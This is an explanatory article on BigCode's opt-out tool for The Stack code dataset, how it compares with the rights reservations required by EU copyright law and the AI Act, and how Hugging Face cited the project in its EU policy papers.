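# BigCode's opt-out model in EU copyright and AI Act policy debates

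## The Stack's opt-out and the EU rules on AI training data

BigCode is an open research collaboration on language models that write computer code, led by Hugging Face, which runs a widely used site for sharing AI models and datasets, and ServiceNow, which sells business software. The two companies announced the project on 26 September 2022. A month later, BigCode published The Stack, a dataset of source code that ServiceNow had gathered from public repositories (project folders) on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. BigCode then trained a family of code-writing models, StarCoder, on The Stack and released the first of them in May 2023.

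Developers whose code is in The Stack can look up their repositories and ask BigCode to leave them out of later versions. Hugging Face has since cited this practice in its EU policy papers because EU law places two related duties on companies that offer large AI models. They must respect copyright holders' opt-outs from data mining, and they must publish a summary of their training data. Whether BigCode's procedure could serve as a model for regulators depends first on how it works and what the law requires.

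### A removal request, step by step

To opt out, a developer starts at BigCode's web page *Am I in The Stack?*, entering a GitHub username and choosing a dataset version. According to its published source code, the page looks the name up in a database and lists every matching repository in that version. It requires no proof of identity, so anyone can check any username. For The Stack v2, each match links to Software Heritage, the archive of public source code from which BigCode built that version. Software Heritage keeps repositories after they disappear from GitHub, so The Stack v2 may contain code that its owner has since deleted from the site.

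If the lookup finds a match, the page links to a GitHub "issue" (a post used to make requests to a project) with the list of repositories already filled in. The developer can remove repositories from the list or write "all". The request can also cover commits (records of individual changes to code) and the developer's GitHub issues. The process takes two clicks for someone already logged in to GitHub, according to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023).

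To verify ownership, BigCode then checks that the account filing the request has the same username as the owner of the repositories. GitHub has already authenticated that account, so BigCode can validate the request automatically. *The Stack* (Kocetkov, Li and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the dataset, describes a more laborious first version of the procedure. Developers submitted their username and email address through a form, received an invitation to a private repository, opened an issue there, and waited for a manual check. A request at that stage covered all of a user's public repositories, and the user could not select only some of them.

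Once an opt-out request is validated, BigCode stores it with pointers to the code so that those repositories stay out of every future version of The Stack. Earlier versions do not change, and neither do models already trained on them. Hughes and colleagues call removing specific information from a trained model an open technical challenge.

The opt-out's design limits it in two ways. BigCode deliberately copied GitHub's arrangement, in which the repository owner decides, so programmers cannot use the opt-out to withdraw code they contributed to someone else's repository. A request also does not cover copies in other people's repositories. Open-source licences allow such copying, and Li and colleagues acknowledged in *StarCoder* (2023) that the copies are hard to eliminate when the copyright owner opts out.

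### Versions and cut-off dates

Each version of The Stack has a cut-off date for opt-out requests, and later requests have to wait for the next version. BigCode's *Datasets* page gives the dates for the first three versions, and its *Dataset Card for The Stack* adds the date for v1.3. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov et al., 2024) gives the date for the second generation. The third generation is documented separately in Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*.

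| Version | Released | Covers requests made by | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1.0 | October 2022 | None | 30 programming languages, 18 licences |
| v1.1 | December 2022 | 15 November 2022 | 358 languages, 193 licences; three weak copyleft licences dropped |
| v1.2 | March 2023 | 9 February 2023 | Some malicious files removed; training data for StarCoder |
| v2.0.1 | Early 2024 | 20 November 2023 | Code from Software Heritage; training data for StarCoder2 |
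| v1.3 | 2026 | 29 July 2026 | Repositories of users and organisations no longer on GitHub dropped |
| v3.0 | 2026 | No single date given | New crawl of GitHub, completed on 7 August 2025 |

The opt-out cut-off for v1.1 is uncertain. *SantaCoder* (Ben Allal et al., 2023), a report on a small model that BigCode trained before StarCoder, gives the date as 31 October 2022 instead of 15 November. The Stack was released on 27 October and the lookup tool on 15 November, so developers had four days and no tool if the earlier date is right, and had the tool for only one day if the later date is. BigCode followed a better order for StarCoder2. It announced on X that a training run was coming, then loaded the new repositories into the tool before closing the opt-out list.

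The education company DeepLearning.AI reports in *Fresh Data for Coding Models* that Hugging Face's own code research team, rather than BigCode, produced the current generation, The Stack v3, and credited BigCode's groundwork on dataset governance. The full corpus holds 113.7 terabytes of code from 224 million repositories, compared with 6.4 terabytes in the first generation. Developers still use the same lookup tool and instructions, and Hugging Face promises to remove the repositories of people who have opted out before each patch release.

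### What downloaders agree to

BigCode's terms of use, which users must accept before downloading the dataset, address the risk that people will keep training on an old version after a new one is released. Under the terms for the first generation, users agree to update any copy to "the most recent usable version" that the maintainers specify, and BigCode promises to email them when that version changes. Anyone who hosts or shares a copy must attach the same terms and require the next user to accept them. Users must also follow the original licence of each piece of code, including any requirement to credit the author.

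In return, BigCode planned to update the dataset every three months, though it said the number of requests might change the schedule. It also committed that if it could no longer maintain the dataset, it would stop distributing it in its existing form and narrow the permitted uses, including training new models.

The obligation to update has weakened from one generation of The Stack to the next. BigCode's *Terms of Use for The Stack v2* keep it but don't require users to pass the terms along. They also add conditions from Software Heritage, including a separate agreement for bulk downloads. The Stack v3 is released under a general open-data licence, the Open Data Commons Attribution License, and its dataset card has no clause on updating. Even under the strongest version of the obligation, downloaders promise only to update their copies of the dataset, not to change models trained on old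 copies. BigCode, like its users, can be criticised for keeping old copies. One developer protested, in a post titled *HuggingFace must cease distributing The Stack v2 and StarCoder2*, that v2.0.1 remained available after v2.1 had dropped the developer's code.

### Why BigCode did not rely on licences alone

BigCode had already filtered the code by licence. For the first generation it kept code under permissive licences, which allow reuse with few conditions, and left out copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a derived work to pass on the same freedoms. Advocates of copyleft had objected that code models and their output violate those terms. The filter was severe: in the 30 languages of the first release, only about a tenth of the collected data passed it. (The second and third generations also admit files with no detected licence.)

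An open-source licence usually signals that the author is willing to see the work reused, and Hughes and colleagues started from that point. But many developers chose their licences before code-writing models existed, and consent to reuse by other programmers is weak evidence of consent to training. Kocetkov and colleagues wrote that even if the rules permit training on public code, one could argue that its creators should have meaningful control over whether a dataset includes it. The removal request was meant to give them that control.

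The reasons developers gave for opting out support this reading, because developers cannot express any of them by choosing one open-source licence over another. Some would have preferred an opt-in system. Others thought it unfair that BigCode used their work without payment, feared legal liability if a model's output was traced back to them, or had left personal information in their files.

BigCode's documents describe its licence filter inconsistently. The governance card states that the project kept only licences without an attribution clause, because it could not guarantee that a model would credit the developers whose code it was trained on. Yet the terms of use tell downloaders to observe attribution clauses "when relevant", and the two permissive licences that Kocetkov and colleagues detected most often, MIT and Apache 2.0, both require users to preserve copyright notices. The terms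 of use therefore seem to describe the dataset more accurately.

### The copyright directive: two exceptions and one reservation

When the two BigCode documents discuss the law, they mention the American doctrine of fair use and the EU's data protection regulation. But the EU's copyright rules on training data come chiefly from the 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market, which member states had to write into national law by June 2021.

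Copying a protected work normally requires the rightholder's permission, and a computer cannot analyse a work without copying it. The directive therefore creates two exceptions for text and data mining (TDM). It defines TDM as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, treats TDM as covering the training of AI models.

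Article 3 of the directive allows research organisations and cultural heritage institutions to copy works to which they have lawful access in order to mine them for scientific research. Rightholders cannot opt out, and Article 7 makes contract terms to the contrary unenforceable. Unlike Article 4, however, Article 3 does not lift the exclusive rights that a separate 2009 directive grants over computer programs, including source code.

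Article 4 is the general exception. It lets anyone, including companies, mine works they have lawful access to, for any purpose, and keep copies for as long as the mining requires. Under Article 4(3), the exception applies only where the rightholder has not "expressly reserved" the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content that is publicly available online. Recital 18 (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law) gives metadata and a website's terms and conditions as examples.

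This rights reservation is the legal opt-out that Hugging Face's policy papers refer to. A rightholder makes it once, in advance, without having to know or contact whoever is mining the work. The general exception then no longer covers the work, so a miner needs permission or another legal ground to use it.

### The AI Act: a copyright policy and a public summary

The AI Act builds on that reservation. Article 53 imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks. They apply to whoever puts the model on the market, so publishing a dataset does not by itself trigger them.

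Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, in particular, for identifying and respecting rights reservations under Article 4(3), "including through state-of-the-art technologies". Recital 106 extends this duty to every provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the training took place. Its stated aim is to keep providers from gaining an advantage by training under laxer copyright rules abroad. Providers can use the EU's voluntary 2025 Code of Practice to show that they meet this duty.

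Article 53(1)(d) requires providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. Under Recital 107, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and should help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. A provider might list the main datasets and describe the remaining sources in prose, with due regard for trade secrets.

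Providers must use an official template for the summary. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes its contents. A provider must list all large publicly available datasets, name its web crawlers, state the period in which they collected data, and list the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The provider must publish the summary by the time the model reaches the EU market. If training continues on new data, the provider must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is material.

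Article 53(2) exempts many providers of open-source models from two obligations concerning technical documentation, but all of them must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. According to Recital 104, these duties remain because releasing a model under an open licence does not necessarily reveal what data went into it or how the developer complied with copyright law.

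Both duties have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's FAQ as of May 2026, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises such models, can enforce the summary requirement from 2 August 2026. A provider that fails to publish a summary risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If they cannot recover some of the information, or could do so only with disproportionate effort, they must state and justify the gaps in the summary.

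## How Hugging Face cited BigCode in EU policy papers

Hugging Face was citing BigCode to EU lawmakers by April 2023, while the European Parliament was still amending the AI Act. It later used the project as an example in a memo on training data and in a guide for developers. In other papers on the same rules, including a long position paper on the Act, it did not mention BigCode.

### First contacts with the European Parliament

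Members of BigCode's core team presented the project to the European Parliament's Innovation Lab, at the Lab's invitation, and answered questions. Hughes and colleagues date the meeting to 1 February 2022 in BigCode's governance card, but the year is almost certainly a slip for 2023. BigCode did not announce itself until September 2022, and the card's timeline puts the meeting after the release of SantaCoder that December. The card also cites a post on X (then Twitter) about the meeting. X gives later posts higher numbers, and this post's number falls between those of posts from December 2022 and April 2023. The next entry in the timeline, on The Stack v1.2, has the same wrong year.

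*Am I in The Stack* had been online for about eleven weeks by then. Hughes and colleagues do not record whether the team discussed the tool at the meeting or asked the Lab for anything. They describe such meetings as a way to "inform and educate" policymakers. The Lab is not one of the committees that amend legislation, so the meeting is weak evidence that the team had contact with the people writing the AI Act.

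In April 2023, Hugging Face and seven other organisations, among them GitHub, Creative Commons and Wikimedia, wrote to four members of the European Parliament, including the two who led its work on the AI Act. The draft Act exempted open-source AI unless someone deployed it commercially or used it in a category the Act regulated, such as high-risk systems. One clause denied this exemption to every open-source general-purpose model. In their letter, *AI Act open source exemption* (Open Future, 2023), the signatories asked the Parliament to strike that clause.

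BigCode appears in one sentence of the letter. The signatories say Hugging Face hosts open collaborations that help developers understand regulation, devise new forms of governance and "directly involve data subjects", and they link the last point to the removal tool *Am I in The Stack*. The other collaboration they name is BigScience, which produced the multilingual language model BLOOM and inspired BigCode. They do not mention copyright or the TDM exception. They use the removal tool as a sign that open projects behave responsibly, to support their request for lighter rules.

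Three months later, Hugging Face and five of the same organisations signed a much longer paper, EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. The paper does not mention BigCode, although StarCoder was already public. Its main examples of open development are BigScience, the non-profit research group EleutherAI, and LAION, a German non-profit that publishes datasets of images and captions. The signatories cite the search engine for BLOOM's training data to show that people can inspect what a model was trained on.

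The signatories made five requests of the EU's negotiators:

- define "AI components" clearly
- confirm that developing open-source components together, or sharing them in public repositories, does not trigger the Act's duties
- have the planned AI Office work with open-source developers
- let researchers test systems in real-world conditions to a limited extent
- scale the duties on "foundation models", the Parliament's term for large general models, to the model's use and its developer's resources

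In the last request, the signatories accepted that some duties should apply to every foundation model on the market. These included the Parliament's proposed requirement to summarize copyrighted training data, the forerunner of today's public summary. They also said that meaningful transparency about training data should cover where the data came from, what it consists of and how the developer processed it. Hugging Face therefore supported a public summary in principle before the Act was final, but did not cite BigCode when arguing for it.

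### The 2023 memo on training data

BigCode features more prominently in Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI*, a memo that Yacine Jernite published later in 2023. Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, had joined BigCode's core team and co-written its governance card. His main complaint in the memo is that large developers were disclosing less about their training data just as regulators were beginning to need the information. For example, Google published enough code in 2019 for others to rebuild its C4 web dataset, but in 2023 it described the training data of its PaLM 2 model in a single sentence.

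Jernite argues that several EU laws cannot work without such disclosure. Under data protection law, people can ask a company to erase their personal data. Because removing data from a trained model remains an unsolved problem, Jernite prefers deleting it from current and future versions of the dataset. But people can request this only if they know what the developer collected. Under copyright law, rightholders can reserve their rights, but they have little reason to invest in machine-readable ways of doing so if they cannot see whether developers respect those reservations. Regulators and users also need to know what is in the data to judge whether a developer took enough care to avoid discrimination, or whether a model scored well on a test because it had seen the answers in training.

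Jernite cites The Stack as evidence that developers can meet these needs without simply putting a dataset online and leaving it there. The first example is the rule in BigCode's terms of use that downloaders must keep their copies up to date, which extends removal requests to those copies. Jernite pairs it with ROOTS, the dataset behind BLOOM, which researchers can obtain on request for a specific purpose. Another example is a data portrait, a tool that lets users check which parts of a piece of AI-generated code are in The Stack. Jernite adds that developers can support opt-outs by using metadata to let people check whether a dataset includes their work. The *Am I in The Stack* page works this way, though the memo does not name it at this point.

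The update rule has turned out to be a weaker example than it looked in 2023. Under the rule, removal requests reach dataset users only when BigCode publishes a new version, and the cut-off dates of v1.2 and v1.3 are more than three years apart. Someone who stayed with the first generation of the dataset could therefore comply with the rule for all that time without removing any more repositories.

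In the memo, Jernite asks lawmakers to set a minimum standard of public transparency for any developer who uses data in which outsiders hold rights. Developers would have to give enough detail for researchers and civil society to examine the data, but they could do this through documentation and search tools, without releasing the whole dataset. Jernite also asks lawmakers to support the sharing of open datasets by issuing practical guidance on the laws that govern public data. The memo's main example of a rule that needs such guidance is the opt-out in the TDM exception.

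Neither request would oblige other developers to copy BigCode's procedure. Jernite comes closest to making a legal claim when writing that such transparency tools "offer means of enacting and verifying opt-out by data subjects" under the TDM exception. The phrase mixes data protection law with copyright law. A "data subject" is a person whose personal data someone processes, whereas the copyright directive gives the rights reservation to rightholders. A programmer whose code is in The Stack may well be both, so the difference is easy to miss in BigCode's case.

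### The 2024 guide for developers

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. On 2 December, Bruna Trevelin, Lucie-Aimée Kaffee and Jernite explained open-source developers' duties under the Act in Hugging Face's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* (2024). On the duty to respect opt-outs, they concede that there is no settled technical way for rightholders to express them. As "a good start", they recommend following robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner states what crawlers may collect, and using the service of Spawning, a company that keeps a registry of works whose creators do not want AI developers to train on them.

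The paper then cites *Am I in The Stack* and a Spawning widget for datasets of image links as examples of how projects on Hugging Face have implemented opt-outs. It says that with these tools, creators "can simply opt out" of the use of their copyrighted material for AI training. This overstates what *Am I in The Stack* does, because a removal request applies only to future versions of one dataset and doesn't affect companies that collect code from GitHub themselves.

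This guide is the only one of Hugging Face's EU papers discussed here that presents BigCode's tool as help with a specific duty under the AI Act. It is written for developers and makes no requests of regulators, though it encourages readers to take part in the consultations on how to apply the Act. It is labeled "not legal advice" and does not explain how running such a page would satisfy Article 53.

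### Comments on the Code of Practice

The EU was drafting the Code of Practice at the same time, and Hugging Face took part. Ten days after the guide, it published *EU AI Act* (Hugging Face, 2024), a summary of its comments on the first draft. The summary does not mention BigCode. The company warned that if procedures for rights reservations and copyright complaints were fragmented, small developers would struggle to find the right tools and standards, and copyright holders would have to deal with many crawlers and model developers one at a time. It opposed making each developer write its own copyright policy and asked for common guidance on what an acceptable policy looks like at each stage of development. It also objected to requirements it thought developers of open datasets could not meet because of how they are organised.

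BigCode's own procedure covers only one dataset. If every developer set up something similar, programmers would have to find each developer's opt-out page and file a separate request, which is the kind of burden Hugging Face told the drafters to avoid. The example therefore supports a common standard better than it supports wider use of BigCode's method, even if no such standard existed when BigCode offered its procedure.

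In *EU AI Act* (Hugging Face, 2025), its March 2025 comments on the third draft, Hugging Face again did not cite BigCode. It welcomed the prospect of an EU process for defining which opt-out mechanisms count as widely accepted, because small developers cannot afford the lawyers to work this out themselves. It still considered a copyright policy a heavy demand on organisations that release models for any use in any country, and found the relief for small companies less clear than in the second draft.

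A month later, *Consent by Design* (Hugging Face, 2025), a blog post not addressed to the EU, described *Am I in The Stack* at length. It calls the tool "retroactive consent management" because people learn only afterwards that a dataset contains their work. The post also says that FineWeb, Hugging Face's large dataset of web text, follows BigCode's model, though FineWeb has a general removal form and no lookup tool for individual contributors. This is direct evidence that BigCode influenced another dataset, but one from the same company.

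The post also argues that users and developers should shape standards of consent together instead of having them "imposed from above". In March Hugging Face had welcomed an EU process for agreeing on accepted mechanisms. The two positions are compatible if practitioners develop the methods and the EU then endorses some of them, but the company does not make that argument in either text.

By August 2025 the Code of Practice was finished, and Jernite, Kaffee and Trevelin wrote a new guide, *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (Hugging Face, 2025), with colleagues at Hugging Face, the Mozilla Foundation and the Linux Foundation. Its copyright advice, taken from the Code, is to follow robots.txt and other machine-readable reservations when crawling and to name a contact for complaints. They dropped *Am I in The Stack*, probably because they no longer needed examples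 from individual projects once official guidance existed.

They refer readers to the public summary for SmolLM3, a small language model that Hugging Face trained on public datasets. In that summary, Hugging Face (2025) leaves opt-outs to the curators of the component datasets and says their approaches vary but "typically include" following robots.txt and other opt-out mechanisms.

### Citations by others and the question of influence

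Outside Hugging Face, The Turing Way, an online handbook on reproducible research, includes a case study of BigCode's data governance. The handbook's community had ties to BigCode. According to Hughes and colleagues, BigCode members carried out research in early 2023 with The Turing Way and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre for data science and AI, and the Institute's Jennifer Ding co-wrote the governance card. The handbook is written for researchers and has no role in EU policy.

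Open Future, which works on EU policy, signed both coalition papers but left BigCode out of a survey of opt-out tools in a 2023 brief. A 2024 proposal for the public summary thanks Jernite for feedback, which is evidence only of contact with a member of BigCode's core team.

The EU's consultations make influence hard to trace. The European Commission's *Industry, academia and civil society contribute to the work* (2024) reports almost 430 submissions in September 2024 to a consultation on the planned Code of Practice. Hugging Face sent one of them. The AI Office had told respondents that it would aggregate the results and not quote anyone directly, according to the consultation form completed by COMMUNIA (2024), an association that campaigns for the public domain. Results published this way cannot show whether one company's example persuaded anybody.

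EU lawmakers created the rights reservation in 2019, three years before BigCode existed, so BigCode cannot have inspired it. Hugging Face does not claim in any of the papers described above that BigCode shaped a provision of the AI Act or the Code of Practice, and none of the evidence here shows that it did.

### Proof of feasibility, compliance tool, example of openness

Hugging Face's papers use BigCode in three ways, each of which needs different evidence. Jernite's memo uses it mainly to argue that an opt-out is feasible, by showing that the curators of a very large dataset can let people look up their work, accept opt-out requests and pass them on to downloaders. BigCode's record supports much of this, though updates have been slow, and outsiders can check it because the lookup page and its source code are public. But the record shows only that one project managed an opt-out for code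 on GitHub, and regulators still have to decide whether the law should require one.

The December 2024 guide presents BigCode's page as a compliance tool. That claim depends on what Article 4(3) of the copyright directive and Article 53 of the AI Act require, and the guide contains no legal argument for it.

BigCode is an example of openness in the April 2023 letter and parts of the memo. Jernite groups it with BigScience and EleutherAI as projects that use the "full range" of transparency tools while larger companies disclose less. Some of BigCode's own research suggests that people value this openness for its own sake. In interviews and workshops with 50 participants, Hughes and colleagues found that everyone had a positive impression of *Am I in The Stack* and that no one they interviewed wanted to opt out. Participants mostly valued BigCode's tools for making them aware of how developers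 use data. However, openness is separate from respect for rightholders' choices, since a developer could fully document a dataset and still ignore every reservation.

Hugging Face also has a stake in how regulators see BigCode's example. Besides co-leading BigCode, it hosts The Stack and supplied the computing cluster on which BigCode trained StarCoder. Its business depends on people sharing models and datasets on its site, and those people would benefit from the lighter duties and clearer guidance it requested. Hugging Face says openly that its researchers and developers "translate our lessons to policy".

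Hugging Face has not consistently disclosed its connection to BigCode. The April 2023 letter names Hugging Face as BigCode's host. The December 2024 guide presents BigCode's tool as the work of one of several "projects on Hugging Face", a phrase that could also describe any outside group with an account on the site. Jernite's memo praises BigCode in a passage on smaller companies and non-profits without mentioning that Hugging Face co-leads the project or that Jernite belonged to its core team. A policymaker who read only the guide or the memo could easily mistake BigCode for a precedent independent of Hugging Face.

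## Does BigCode's practice meet the two EU duties?

BigCode's practice alone meets neither duty. A removal request takes code out of only one dataset, but a provider's copyright policy must deal with reservations of rights that rightholders address to everyone. Publishing The Stack reveals more about training data than a public summary does, but a provider must still publish a summary for its model.

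### How a removal request differs from a rights reservation

| | Removal request | Rights reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Who can make it | Whoever owns the GitHub account holding the repository | Whoever holds the rights in the work |
| Where it is made | In a GitHub issue addressed to BigCode | With the work or on its website, in an "appropriate manner" |
| Whom it binds | BigCode, by its own promise, and downloaders who agreed to update | Anyone who relies on the general TDM exception |
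| When it works | After copying, from the next version | Before copying |

BigCode checks who owns the account without checking who owns the copyright, and the two are often different. In *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a contributor to NixOS, an open-source operating system, objected to the use of their code but could not file a request for the organisation's repositories. Someone who uploads another person's code, however, can have it removed without holding any rights in it.

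Hugging Face has blurred the distinction in an official compliance document, its summary for the small language model SmolLM3. In the section on measures to respect rights reservations, Hugging Face cites the opt-out in The Stack v2 and says it used the latest version of each dataset to carry over any reservation "expressed to the dataset custodian". But rightholders do not have to contact a custodian to reserve their rights, and BigCode's list of requests does not include reservations that programmers made elsewhere.

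Opt-outs also carried over only in part. Hugging Face says The Stack v2 was last updated on 3 April 2024, and its *SmolLM3-3B Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) is dated 25 July 2025. Requests that developers filed in the 15 months between those dates could not have affected the model.

### Three repositories

The MIT licence, one of the most common permissive licences, lets anyone use, copy and modify the code, so a company that follows its terms does not need the TDM exception. A developer who reserves rights over MIT-licensed code would change little, because the reservation removes the exception but does not revoke the licence. BigCode's removal request gives this developer a way to keep code out of a training set after licensing it publicly, which EU copyright law does not provide.

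The attribution condition complicates this. The MIT licence requires its notice to accompany all copies or "substantial portions" of the software. A dataset of source files contains copies. It is disputed whether a trained model does, though the developer of a model that reproduces a long passage without the notice is in a weak legal position. A company that breaks the condition may lose the licence's protection for that copying and have to rely on the TDM exception, in which case a reservation would matter after all.

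In *Legal issue(s)*, a complaint posted on the page for The Stack v2, a user argues that BigCode breaches most permissive licences by leaving attribution to downloaders. For The Stack v3, Hugging Face records each file's repository, commit and detected licences, which helps users give credit but does not supply the notice that the MIT licence requires. Many source files include the notice in their opening lines, so the complaint is stronger for files that depend on a separate licence file.

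If a repository has no licence, its author keeps all rights, and copying the code requires permission or an exception. The second and third generations of The Stack include such files. In the EU, the general TDM exception can cover the copying needed for training if the code is lawfully accessible and the author has not reserved the right, so the complaint goes too far in calling the inclusion of these files an obvious copyright violation. A reservation matters here because the company has no licence to rely on instead of the exception.

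However, the exception covers copying for mining, not republication. With The Stack v2, BigCode supplied identifiers, and users fetched the files from Software Heritage. The Stack v3 contains the files themselves, so Hugging Face now distributes unlicensed code directly and needs another legal basis for doing so in the EU. The complaint is right that an opt-out does not provide one.

Finally, when a stranger copies a permissively licensed repository into their own account, the author's removal request does not cover the copy, and a search for the author's username will not find it. Deduplication can make this worse, because Hugging Face keeps only one file from each group of near-identical files in The Stack v3's training set, preferring the repository with the most stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes). If the stranger's copy has more stars, the author's code appears only under the stranger's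 name. Hugging Face skipped forks (copies made with GitHub's own copying function) with fewer than five stars, but this rule does not exclude ordinary re-uploads.

A rights reservation has a similar weakness in practice. The author keeps the right, but a signal attached to one website or repository is not copied along with the work, and Article 4(3) leaves open whether that signal still counts for copies hosted elsewhere. Metadata inside the file would be copied with it, but *Copyright & AI* (de Champris, 2026), an article on a technology trade association's site, objects that people can alter such metadata and that it is routinely stripped.

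### What counts as machine-readable

A reservation for online content has to be machine-readable or expressed in some comparable way, and courts disagree about what that means. The fullest ruling so far is *Kneschke v. LAION*, which the higher regional court in Hamburg decided on appeal in December 2025. LAION had downloaded a photographer's pictures while building its LAION-5B dataset and used a trained model to check whether the captions matched the pictures. The pictures came from a platform whose terms contained a reservation in ordinary prose.

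The appeal court held that both TDM exceptions covered LAION's copying. According to *LAION Round 2*, Wolters Kluwer's two-part commentary on the case, the court required that software be able to capture a reservation's text and interpret it well enough to exclude the content automatically. The court found that the platform's plain-language reservation failed this test given the technology of the second half of 2021, when LAION made its copies. The lower court had suggested the opposite in 2024, because large language models can understand unstructured text. A company that collected data in 2025 could not safely rely on the appeal ruling to ignore a plain-language reservation.

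Two other national rulings, neither about AI training, differ on the form a reservation must take. In 2024 an Amsterdam court required reservations to be in a form that automated systems can detect and process, but did not require a particular standard. In October 2025 a Danish court accepted a scraping ban in a website's ordinary policy page.

The Code of Practice is more specific. Under its Measure 1.3, model providers that crawl the web, or have others do it for them, commit to follow robots.txt. They must also honour other protocols that standards bodies have adopted, or that are workable, widely used and "generally agreed" in discussions at EU level. A removal request addressed to a single project is not one of these protocols.

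Programmers on GitHub also cannot easily use robots.txt, the method the Code favours, because GitHub controls the file for its site. In *Opt-out form*, a discussion on the dataset's page, one developer asked for "something akin to robots.txt but for code repositories". Hugging Face's licence filter suggests that this would be feasible. To build The Stack v3, Hugging Face scanned files with names such as LICENSE, NOTICE and README, and excluded code under licences it classed as non-permissive. Software can therefore find legal text in a repository and act on it, much as the Hamburg test requires. But the filter looks for known licences. If a developer reserved TDM rights in a README but included no licence, the filter would probably class the code as "no licence", and Hugging Face keeps code in that class.

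A Commission consultation that closed in January 2026 was meant to lead to a list of generally agreed opt-out methods. De Champris reports that participants disagreed at the first workshop in June and that the Commission then delayed the second. De Champris also argues that none of the seven methods under discussion is fit for purpose, but writes as an interested party, complaining that the Commission excluded technology trade associations from the workshops. There was still no agreed standard in October, according to Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), which proposed an EU registry of opt-outs.

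At the end of October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI promised that by 2027 they would support a few lines in robots.txt that tell all crawlers not to use a site for AI training. The proposal has no official status at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that standardised robots.txt, but Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, expects that adoption by these companies might make it a standard in practice. GitHub would still make the choice for the code it hosts.

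All of these efforts rest on the assumption that the TDM exception covers AI training. The EU's Court of Justice has its first chance to decide this in *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25), brought by a Hungarian operator of news sites. According to the CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Hungarian court asked four questions, two about training and two about the answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gives.

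The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November, advised the Court to reject the training questions as hypothetical, because nothing indicated that Google had trained Gemini on the company's articles. Szpunar discussed them anyway, but warned that some of these views were provisional. He treated training as involving the reproduction of protected works, and found that the "three-step test", an international limit on copyright exceptions, does not require a different reading of the TDM exception. Both points fit the view that training is lawful unless the rightholder opts out. But the opinion does not bind the judges, and if they follow it on admissibility, they will leave the training question for a later case.

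### The public summary and a searchable dataset

In 2024 Open Future and Mozilla proposed a blueprint for the public summary, with precise figures on the size, composition and origin of datasets. The Commission's template of July 2025 is looser, and Open Future complains in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that it accepts broad ranges instead. In its entry for SmolLM3, for example, Hugging Face selected a box that covers anything over 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), but volunteered the actual figure of 11 trillion.

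A provider filling in the six-page template must list large public datasets and crawled domains, and describe any private, user or synthetic data. If it used only part of a large public dataset, it explains in general terms how it chose that part. The last section covers the steps the provider took to respect rights reservations and remove illegal content.

A programmer can't learn from any of this whether a particular repository is in the training data. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), Shen, Liu and colleagues distinguish documentation about a dataset from access to it. Access can mean checking whether one item is included, seeing a sample, or obtaining everything. The public summary is documentation, *Am I in The Stack* lets programmers check whether their code is included, and BigCode gives full access by releasing The Stack itself.

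| Disclosure | What a developer can find out |
|---|---|
| Public summary | Whether a model's provider used The Stack, and roughly how it selected from it |
| *Am I in The Stack* | Whether a given version includes repositories under a given username |
| The downloaded dataset | Whether a particular file is included, even under someone else's name |

For example, a PHP programmer can learn from SmolLM3's summary that Hugging Face used The Stack v2 and that PHP is among the 16 languages it took from the dataset. The programmer can then look up their username, but would need the data itself to find copies of their code in other accounts. The Stack v3 makes this easier by giving every file a fingerprint computed from its contents. Programmers can compute the fingerprint of their own file and search the full corpus for exact matches. Even a match would not prove that a model had learned from the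 file, since developers often filter a dataset again before training.

The programmer needs the summary to learn which models might have trained on their code, because The Stack contains no record of who trained on it. Without the lookup tool, they would know only that a model's training data included a very large collection of code. If a provider did its own crawl of GitHub, the summary might list only GitHub's domain. BigCode's practice is most useful here as a supplement to the legal duty.

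### How good are the published summaries?

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, tested the five summaries they could find in January 2026. They divided the template into 242 checks and marked each one as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), giving more weight to important checks. Checks on clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness made up a transparency score, and those on accessibility and comprehension made up a usefulness score. One evaluator marked each summary and another reviewed the marks.

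| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

SmolLM3 scored 96% for transparency and 100% for usefulness in the section on public datasets. It lost marks because Hugging Face had put information about synthetic data in the wrong field and because the web page was hard to export. Microsoft had not labelled its Phi-4 document as a public summary, and the evaluators included it only because its structure resembled the template.

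Blankvoort and colleagues describe each overall score as the average of the section scores, but the published numbers do not match. Averaging the section scores for usefulness gives SmolLM3 about 70% instead of the published 86%, and Bielik 83% instead of 71%, which puts Bielik ahead. The evaluators also chose the weights themselves and did not test them with copyright holders or regulators. Mozilla, which co-wrote the 2024 blueprint, funded the work.

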